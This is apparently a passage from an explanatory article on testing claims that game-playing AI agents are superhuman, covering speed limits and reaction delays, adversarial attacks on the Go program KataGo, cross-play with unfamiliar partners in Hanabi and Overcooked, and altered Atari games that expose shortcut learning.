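| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the limit on actions made almost no difference to the agent's strength. At 10% of the limit, or about 26 actions per minute, it was much weaker but still far above the game's built-in "elite" opponent, which had a rating of 603. Clicking speed could not explain a human's loss to an agent that slow. The ratings come from games against other programs, so they don't measure how the agent would do against people, but much of its ability clearly didn't depend on speed.

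Surprisingly, raising the action limit also made the agents worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents allowed more actions spent their training refining unit control instead of learning varied strategies. If so, superhuman speed can weaken an agent's strategy as well as inflate its results.

The effect of the camera is less clear. MaNa won the broadcast game against a prototype of AlphaStar that had to move a camera. In the ten earlier games, AlphaStar had seen every visible unit on the map at once. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* stressed that the agent lost as soon as it no longer had this advantage. But the prototype had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa, and he had found a way to make it mismanage its army. In a test with agents that had only learned to imitate people, adding the camera reduced the win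 rate against the elite opponent from 96% to 87%.

Some differences remained even under the stricter rules. AlphaStar received a list of units and their attributes instead of a picture, including details that people have to remember or infer, such as how soon an enemy can fire again. It could also select units anywhere on the map. TLO, who advised DeepMind and co-authored the paper, called the agent's control excellent but said it "doesn't feel superhuman".

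### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five, in which each player controls a hero with special abilities. OpenAI Five, a team of AI agents, lost to professionals at the game's biggest event in 2018. In April 2019 it beat OG, the world champions. It then played against the public for four days and won 99.4% of its competitive games. OpenAI counted a game as a win if the human players abandoned it.

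OpenAI Five reacted in about 200 milliseconds. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats reaction time as the key measure of dexterity in the game and puts typical human visual reaction time at about 250 milliseconds. The two figures are close, but human figures of this kind usually come from simple tests in which a person waits for one signal. In a team fight, a player has to notice which of several enemies is casting a spell, choose a response and aim it. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) cites the AI researcher Mike Cook, who saw the agents interrupt spells and coordinate powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people.

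The agents also got their information directly from the game. At any moment they had the health and attack value of every unit in sight, while a person would have to click on each unit to see them. The agents acted by specifying an ability, a target and an offset, so they did not have to aim a mouse. Unlike the later AlphaStar, they also did not have to move a camera.

OpenAI had also simplified the game. In early versions, the bots didn't have to deal with Roshan, a powerful monster that teams often fight over, and each player had an invulnerable courier to deliver items instead of one vulnerable courier for the whole team. OpenAI had dropped most of these changes by the match against OG, but teams still had to choose from a limited set of heroes, so the result applies to a restricted version of Dota 2.

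It is hard to tell how much of the 99.4% came from decisions. OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group fights, where fast and well-coordinated abilities help most. It also used abilities with long recharge times more readily than people, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. That could be good strategy for anyone, or only for a team that hardly ever misses. Cook warned that skill in team fights can make an agent look better at the whole game than it is. Having OpenAI Five play the same opponents with slower reactions and a limited camera view would help settle this.

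### Delay curves in Super Smash Bros. Melee

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a stage. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained an agent that read positions and movements from the game's memory and reacted within two frames, or 33 milliseconds. They took it to two tournaments, where it faced ten players ranked between 16th and 70th. It knocked them out 65 times, lost 36 lives, and came out ahead against each of them.

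How much such reactions help depends on the game's timing. *FootsiesGym* (2026), which introduces a simpler fighting game for testing agents, treats an attack's startup, the frames before it can hit, as the time available to block it on reaction. A defender who needs $d$ frames to react to an attack with $s$ startup frames has $s-d$ frames left, and has to guess if that number is zero or less.

In the tournament games, both sides played Captain Falcon, whose attacks take around 15 frames to become active. The agent had 13 frames left to respond to such an attack. A person with a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, or 12 frames, had three. (Firoiu and colleagues point out that a slow character is a poor choice for exploiting fast reactions, but it also gave the agent plenty of warning.)

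They then tried adding a delay. Agents with a delay of two or four frames were still fairly strong, but performance dropped sharply at around six to ten. Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, studied this more systematically by putting each action into a queue so that it took effect $d$ steps later. If the agent acts every $f$ frames in a game that runs at 60 frames per second, its average reaction time in seconds is

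$$T = \frac{df + (f-1)/2}{60}$$

One study trained agents on six Atari games with delays of up to 333 milliseconds. Scores fell significantly as the delay grew in every game except Ms. Pac-Man, where the results were mixed.

Plotting win rate or score against delay gives a delay curve. A steep drop before 200 milliseconds suggests that the agent depends on inhuman reactions, but some of the drop may come from a training method that works poorly with delay. A delayed agent has to choose each action without seeing the state of the game in which it will take effect, and it has to account for the actions already in the queue. The 2017 agent had 54 possible actions, so a queue of six could hold any of $54^6$, or about 25 billion, sequences.

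People cope by anticipating. Firoiu and colleagues imitated this with a neural network that predicted the state of the game at the moment when the action would take effect. They tested their agents against Professor Pro, the top player in the UK and 41st in the world:

| Agent | Average reaction time | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps of delay, no prediction | 208 ms | 0 | 6 |
| Six steps of delay, with prediction | 208 ms | 3 | 5 |
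| Seven steps of delay, with prediction | 242 ms | 2 | 5 |

The two agents with prediction won 5 of 15 games. With so few games, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Agents with human-like reactions could clearly compete with an expert, but they no longer beat one overall.

Two curves of score against delay are worth plotting. Adding a delay to a finished agent shows how much its existing policy relies on fast reactions. Training a new agent at each delay shows how well the method can play without them. A method whose score drops sharply on the first curve might recover on the second, as people do after getting used to a slow connection.

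Training with a delay can even help. In *FootsiesGym*, a policy trained without delay did better against random play than one trained with 12 frames of delay, but it was generally brittle. The policy with the delay won almost every game against an opponent that did nothing. Like AlphaStar's action limit, a delay takes away an easy advantage, which may push an agent toward more reliable play.

### Seven kinds of fairness

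Canaan and colleagues sort the differences between human and AI players into seven dimensions. The last column applies them to AlphaStar:

| Dimension | What to compare | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The information each side receives, and its form | A list of units instead of a picture |
| Output | Available actions, speed and precision | Direct commands, with no mouse to aim |
| Experience | Time spent playing | Up to 200 years per agent by January 2019 |
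| Knowledge | Material that others have prepared | 971,000 human replays for the later version |
| Compute | Processing power, energy or cost | 32 specialized chips per agent in training, one graphics card in play |
| Psychological | Effects of fatigue, fear and stress | None |
| Common sense | Knowledge from outside the game | None, which favors people |

This check is meant to equalize input and output. These matter less in board games such as Go, where a person can move the pieces for the program without changing the contest. People also usually regulate them in contests among themselves, for example by banning certain equipment. We call it skill when one human player has practiced more or stays calmer than another, but the same advantage can seem unfair when a program has it.

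Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human with a human's experiences. Equalizing every dimension is therefore infeasible, and some attempts would be pointless. For example, a robot arm pressing the keys would make AlphaStar's interface more human, but it would mostly test robotics.

### Is speed a legitimate advantage?

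Speed is part of being good at these games. Professionals train for years to play StarCraft II at several hundred actions per minute, and they aren't required to slow down so that their strategy can be judged separately. Canaan and colleagues point out that fast reactions and access to lots of data can also be extremely useful outside games. They cite a defense of AlphaStar based on the idea that, if the research is meant to produce methods for solving real problems, it is good that the agent found a strategy that makes the most of its strengths.

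This is a good argument for reporting the unrestricted result, but not for treating it as evidence of better planning. The December games show that AlphaStar beat two professionals 10–0, but they don't establish that it made better strategic decisions than they did. It makes sense to report both a restricted and an unrestricted result, much as speedrunners keep separate leaderboards for runs with and without glitches.

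A restricted test can be informative without matching human limits exactly, because its limits can be deliberately harsh. Korzekwa suggests looking for the lowest speed at which people still win at the highest level. In one professional game he examined, the winner's fastest five seconds of combat contained only 18 actions (215 APM). If an agent beats professionals with fewer actions than that, while reacting more slowly than they do and seeing the game through a camera, speed can't explain the win. Precision still could, since 18 perfectly aimed orders are worth more than 18 human ones, so the test should also add human-sized aiming errors.

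## Testing strength with unfamiliar opponents and partners

Slowing an agent to human speed makes a match fairer, but the result still depends on who it played with or against. When a "superhuman" label comes from matches, the next check is to change the agent's opponents or partners.

An Elo rating puts agents and people on one scale by giving each player a number fitted to their results. A 400-point lead predicts about ten wins for every loss. The rating averages over all the opponents a player has met, so it hardly changes if a rarely met opponent beats that player every time.

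*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, reached 5,185. Taken literally, this gap means the best human would win about one game in 1,600. Because humans would win so rarely, only games between programs can establish such a rating, and a weakness that those programs share would not show up in their ratings.

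Suppose an agent wins a share $w_j$ of its games against opponents of type $j$, who make up a share $p_j$ of everyone it meets. Its average and worst-case win rates are

$$\bar{w}=\sum_j p_j w_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_{\min}=\min_j w_j$$

If an agent wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against one special type, its worst-case win rate is 3%. When only one opponent in a thousand is of that type, the agent still wins 98.9% of its games on average.

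### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is a Go program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it considers per move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program, and trained other programs, called adversaries, purely to beat it.

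Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. Here the adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its internal weights. The adversary started with a random network. It first played early versions of KataGo, then later ones, then ones that searched more.

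Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early and then passed as well, which ended the game. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, a few stray enemy stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree that those stones were dead, so this looks more like a scoring exploit than a weakness at Go. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

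They repeated the training against this patched version, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The new adversary found a real weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

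| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (patched) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits (patched) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

By the researchers' estimate, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. (With only 50 games, the last win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.)

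The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the adversary is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs. Those losses rule out the possibility that the researchers simply trained a stronger Go program.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since beaten several other top Go programs the same way.

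### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with these rings to start 0.08% of its training games. The original adversary then won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version that used just 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defenses. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They thought a network that works from small patches might be bad at judging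 large rings.

The table shows the results for newly trained attackers. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary of the work.

| Defended program | Attack | Search visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
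| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input even marks the moves that the rule makes illegal.

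All three defenses failed, but to different degrees. The nine-round version held up well against the separately trained attacker when it searched enough, so a win rate means little without the number of visits. The defended programs were also harder to beat than before, but the separately trained attacker still used less than 5% of the defended program's training compute, and the "gift" attacker used 6%.

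The final program in the nine-round experiment beat all eight earlier attackers, so anyone who tested it only against known attacks would have thought the problem was solved. But later attackers found slightly different rings. Tseng and colleagues write that people find these variants about equally easy to defend against, while KataGo apparently has to learn each one separately. Testing any fix therefore requires a newly trained attacker.

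There is a reasonable case that KataGo is still superhuman. Many professionals and enthusiasts had used it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited these weaknesses until a program was trained specifically to find them. The test is also harsh, because a frozen program can't adapt, while a person would probably catch on after a loss or two. KataGo is clearly better than people at normal Go, but the stronger claim that it is better than any person fails if someone who has studied the attack can win after giving it nine stones.

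### Estimating the worst case

Game theorists call a strategy's weakness against its best possible opponent its exploitability. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that take advantage of those opponents' particular flaws. Its own measure works out how much each of a game's $n$ players could gain by switching to the best reply while the others stay the same, and averages these gains:

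$$g_i=\max_{t}\,u_i(t,s_{-i})-u_i(s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad e(s)=\frac{g_1+\dots+g_n}{n}$$

Here $s$ is the set of strategies in use, $s_{-i}$ is everyone's strategy except player $i$'s, $t$ is any strategy player $i$ could switch to, and $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff. If no player can gain by switching, $e(s)$ is zero and the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

An agent that plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, breaks even against a random player. An opponent who always plays paper beats it in half the games and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 points per game if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Two copies of the agent break even against each other, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25.

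An exact calculation is feasible only in small games. In Go, researchers have to train an exploiter, as Wang and colleagues did. This gives only a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is, because a better exploiter might succeed where the first one failed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same method to agents from several two-player training algorithms, freezing each agent and training an exploiter against it until the exploiter stops improving. Algorithms that train against a range of opponents produced agents that were harder to exploit, but every agent eventually lost more than half of its games to its exploiter.

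Anyone reporting an exploiter's win rate should therefore also give the exploiter's training compute as a share of the agent's, the amount of search each side used, and the exploiter's results against ordinary players. Without those results, we can't tell whether the exploiter found a weakness in the agent or is just a stronger player.

### Private conventions in Hanabi

In cooperative games, the equivalent test is playing with a new partner. Hanabi is a card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. They give each other limited hints about color or number and try to build five stacks of five cards in order, for at most 25 points. Three mistakes end the game.

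In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 two-player Hanabi agents with each of four methods. Agents trained with the same method differed only in network design and random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. The researchers then compared self-play, in which an agent plays with its training partner, to cross-play, in which it plays with the other 11.

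| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + extra task + other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

SAD, or Simplified Action Decoder, was then the best learning method for the game. Its agents score 96% of the maximum in self-play, with their usual partners, but 10% with agents from other training runs, because they had developed private codes. For example, one agent hinted at the fifth color to tell its partner to discard its first card, but an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". All four methods look about equally good when judged by self-play scores alone.

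Other-play discourages such codes by shuffling the names of the colors separately for each player during training, so that "red" can't acquire a secret meaning. The extra task, predicting whether each card is playable, also helps because it encourages agents to act on the literal meaning of hints. Some codes still survive. One agent trained with other-play used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card".

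Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the 1-point levers, but separate runs settle on different ones. Agents trained with other-play all choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one a stranger can single out.

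Here is a cross-play matrix for four agents in this game, where A and B come from self-play and C and D from other-play:

| | A (lever 1) | B (lever 2) | C (lever 10) | D (lever 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each cell is the score when the row's agent plays with the column's agent. The diagonal contains the self-play scores and the other cells the cross-play scores. If $S_{ij}$ is the score in row $i$ and column $j$, the averages for $n$ agents are

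$$\text{self-play}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i S_{ii} \qquad \text{cross-play}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}S_{ij}$$

Agents with high scores only on the diagonal, such as A and B, each have their own convention, while agents that form a block of high scores, such as C and D, share one. The averages over all four agents, 0.95 and 0.15, hide this difference, so it's worth printing the whole matrix.

One weak agent can also lower the average cross-play score. With the extra task, removing the worst of the 12 agents raises it from 17.65 to 21.09. That agent must therefore have averaged only about half a point with its 11 new partners, while most of the others scored well together.

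Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board game club play one game with each of two agents. People averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and ran out of lives in 45% of games. They averaged 9.15 points with a leading self-play agent and ran out of lives in 85%. Players kept their points when they ran out of lives. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three.

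This self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. So agents from the same training program can share conventions that people don't, and a good cross-play score with them doesn't show that an agent will play well with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), which uses another cooperative game, Yokai, also pairs agents whose training programs differ in details such as the type of memory network. Partners that imitate people are a harder test. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, agents trained with other-play scored 23.98 in self-play, 17.36 in cross-play and 12.18 with a bot that imitates human players.

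### Overcooked with human partners

In Overcooked, players run a kitchen together. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple version in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it for 20 points. Some agents trained with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents. The researchers also recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, used half of the recordings to build a model that imitated people, and trained another agent with that model as its partner.

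The agents trained without human data did very well when paired with copies of themselves and far worse when paired with a second model that imitated people, which the researchers had built from the other half of the recordings. In one kitchen with a circular path, the agents usually kept to one direction, either clockwise or counterclockwise, and kept bumping into their partner until the partner gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots and waited while their partner filled the other.

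The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people narrowed the gap by learning to work around the rigid agents. A good score with a human partner may partly reflect that person's flexibility, so it makes sense to record which partner adapts and how scores change over the first few games.

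"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" explains why self-play might work better in competitive games than in cooperative ones. An agent that plans for a perfect opponent can only gain from the opponent's mistakes, while an agent that relies on a perfect partner can lose badly. In the paper's example, the competitive agent expects 3 points and gets 7, and the cooperative one expects 8 and gets 1. But this argument assumes that the competitive agent has correctly worked out its worst case. KataGo hadn't, which is why a terrible Go player could beat it.

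Cooperative games also need a different human baseline, which is how well two people do together. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) uses this baseline in a study with 25 people. Only the agent trained with a deliberately varied set of conventions beat the average of 3.25 that people got with an expert human partner, and the evidence for this is fairly weak (p = 0.045).

### Strange play that people learned from

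A program can also play in ways unfamiliar to humans, as AlphaGo did with Move 37. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human making that move. The article also reports that the share of human moves matching a modern Go program's choice has risen steeply since such programs became public in 2017.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. By this measure, the quality of human play barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo.

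Players also left known sequences earlier. Before AlphaGo, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, the gap was 0.09 points, because new moves had improved by 1.11 points and familiar ones by 0.60.

Memorization can't explain all of this improvement. Move quality still rose when Shin and colleagues left out the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. It also rose in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, and between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21.

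The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the improvement, but *Computers and chess masters* describes a study of Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs. These players didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

A more serious problem is that KataGo does the scoring, so people who copy its style will score better even where its evaluations are wrong. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) also relies on KataGo to measure the tension in a position, and tests that measure with 20 to 200 visits. This is a sensible check for noise, but more search doesn't remove a blind spot that persists at 10 million visits. It would be more convincing to show that players who study with AI start beating equally rated players who don't.

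*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested learning more directly. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself chess. The researchers looked for patterns in its network that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

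Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to the same square. The detour seems to waste time, but the pawn move weakens Black's king, so White can later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't moved.

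*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, describes a small study without a control group, in which the "correct" answer was whatever AlphaZero would play. The grandmasters may have learned only to look for odd moves. Results improved for eight of the 13 patterns, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. According to the preprint, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

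### Telling sound play from brittle play

These cases suggest that strange play is sound if it holds up against new opponents, including ones trained to beat it, and if people can learn it and do better as a result. Move 37 and AlphaZero's bishop move look good by this standard, while KataGo's handling of rings fails the first condition.

The attack on KataGo is an awkward case for the second part of the test. People who learned it did much better, but only against programs with one particular weakness, and the adversary's style of play loses to amateurs. The test should therefore measure whether people improve against many kinds of opponents.

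An exploiter beats KataGo, but people seem to have learned a great deal from programs like it. The test therefore has to apply to individual strategies, since KataGo's openings can be excellent even though it misjudges rings of stones.

A single loss also doesn't prove that an agent's play is brittle. Obscuro is a superhuman agent for Fog of War chess, in which players can't see the whole board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) points out that Obscuro will occasionally lose in two moves to an opponent who happens to play the right moves. Obscuro aims for an equilibrium, which in such games can mean taking small risks at random. An opponent who tries the two-move trick every game also takes a risk, so the relevant measure is the trick's win rate over many games.

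Some sound play is also impossible for people to learn. Computers have solved chess endings with up to seven pieces, and some of the perfect winning lines run for hundreds of moves without any plan that people can follow. If people can learn a strategy and win with it, that is good evidence that it's sound, but their failure to learn it proves little, so results against new opponents should count for more.

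Private conventions are harder to classify. A person could memorize a Hanabi agent's conventions and score well with it, and experienced human players have their own. The agent's conventions are arbitrary but not mistaken, and they work perfectly well for a team of identical agents. They become a fault when the agent has to play with strangers, so anyone reporting a cooperative score should always name the partners.

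## Changing the game to expose shortcuts

Besides testing agents against new opponents, evaluators can change the game itself to find agents that take the right actions for the wrong reasons. An agent's score in the game it trained on can't reveal such a shortcut, because the cue it relies on still works there.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle constantly follows the ball. The paddle's height is therefore almost as good a guide to the ball's height as the ball itself, so an agent can return shots by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

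Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents do learn this shortcut. They trained agents on ordinary Pong with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested them on two altered versions. In one, the opponent is invisible but plays as before. In the other, called "lazy enemy", the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. Neither change affects how the ball flies, but with the opponent hidden, a previously high-scoring agent could no longer catch the ball.

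A simple model shows why ordinary play can't expose this. Let $b$ be the height at which the ball will arrive and $e$ the height of the opponent's paddle, and suppose the agent moves its own paddle to

$$p = w\,b + (1-w)\,e$$

where $w$ is the weight it gives to the ball. In training $e \approx b$, so $p \approx b$ whatever $w$ is. An agent that watches only the ball and one that watches only the opponent play almost identically and get the same score. If the opponent freezes at height $e_0$, the agent misses the right spot by

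$$|p-b| = (1-w)\,|e_0-b|$$

Suppose the ball arrives 60 pixels from the frozen opponent's height, and the agent's paddle reaches 8 pixels above and below its center. With $w = 0.9$ the agent is off by 6 pixels and still returns the ball, but with $w = 0.5$ it is off by 30 pixels and misses.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric* (2025) says Pong agents act mainly on the opponent's paddle, "largely ignoring the ball's trajectory". That may be true of many agents, but a lower score doesn't show this. In this example, any agent with $w$ below about 0.87 misses, including some that rely mostly on the ball.

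### Why the changed game should be easier

If an agent does worse on a harder game, the difficulty may be the whole explanation. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) includes a version of Boxing in which the player can punch only with the right arm. The average score of the PPO agents fell from 90.9 to 1.9 in this version, but the score of the people tested also fell, from 0.6 to −12.8, slightly below random play. The agents may have depended on a narrow trick with the left arm, or boxing with one arm may just be hard.

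Testing on an easier game removes this ambiguity. Someone who can cross a busy road can also cross one where all the cars have stopped, so an agent that fails when the cars stop wasn't crossing the busy road in the way we assumed. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2025) argues for testing agents on simplified versions of the games they trained on.

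A variation makes a game easier only if it makes points easier to get, and removing dangers doesn't always do that. In Enduro, the player has to overtake 200 cars on the first day to stay in the race. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) list a variation that removes all the other cars. This makes driving safer but leaves no cars to overtake, so we could learn nothing about the agent from a low score. They warn that some variations change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, which makes comparisons ambiguous, and they recommend reporting simplifications separately from changes to the graphics, the dynamics or the rewards.

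### Editing the console's memory

Source code for Atari games isn't available, so researchers can't rewrite a rule directly. HackAtari instead changes the console's memory while the game is running. Earlier work had identified which memory cells hold the position, color or visibility of each object. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses lanes of traffic, cells 77 to 86 hold the colors of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move.

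Some changes take more work. Pong stores the opponent's position in two cells and immediately overwrites any change to cell 50, so HackAtari has to alter cell 21. To produce the lazy enemy, HackAtari compares the ball's position with its position one step earlier. Whenever the ball is moving toward the agent, HackAtari resets the opponent to the height where it last touched the ball.

The 2024 release had 50 variations of 16 games. Three of them are:

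- **Stopped cars (Freeway):** the cars are visible but don't move, so the chicken can cross safely.
- **Lazy enemy (Pong):** the opponent stands still while the ball travels toward the agent.
- **No danger (Kangaroo):** the monkeys and the deadly falling coconuts are gone, so the kangaroo can climb to her baby undisturbed.

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on each original game for 10 million frames and tested them on the original and the variation. They also trained new agents on the variation, and had at least three people practice the original and play both versions. Each agent score is the average of three training runs.

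| Variation | Agent, original | Same agent, variation | Agent trained on variation | People, original | People, variation | Random, variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 | −10.8 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Freeway, cars aligned | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 | 0 |
| Freeway, cars one color | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 0 |
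| Frostbite, ice doesn't move | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 | 59.4 |
| Kangaroo, no danger | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 | 135 |
| Pong, lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 | −20.1 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 | 109 |

The agents did worse on every variation, and people did better on all of them except Boxing. In four rows (both Freeway variations, Pong and Space Invaders), the agents outscored people on the original game but scored below them on the variation, so a "superhuman" label based on the original would not have applied to the variation.

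The human figures are rough, though. In Space Invaders without shields, people averaged 726 with a standard deviation of 616. In Donkey Kong without barrels, every player got exactly 50,000, which looks like a ceiling.

### The relative drop in performance

Raw drops aren't comparable across games, so the 2025 study and *JAXtari* both use a relative measure. Let $A$ be a player's advantage, meaning the player's score minus the random score on the same version of the game. With $A_{\text{orig}}$ for the original game and $A_{\text{var}}$ for the variation,

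$$\text{performance change} = \frac{A_{\text{var}}-A_{\text{orig}}}{|A_{\text{orig}}|}$$

Zero means the player beats random play by as much as before. If the player beat random play on the original game, −100% means it has lost that entire advantage. Each version needs its own random score because changing the game can make random play better or worse.

Take the PPO agents in lazy-enemy Pong, with −20.7 as the random score on the original. They were winning by 16 points on average, or about 21 to 5, and now lose by about 21 to 8:

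$$\frac{(-12.6+20.1)-(16.0+20.7)}{|16.0+20.7|}=\frac{7.5-36.7}{36.7}\approx-80\%$$

For the people, the same calculation gives (7.9 − 7.0) / 7.0, or about +13%. This gain of less than one point is well within the noise. The agents' human-normalized score, measured against these players, falls from 524% to 95%.

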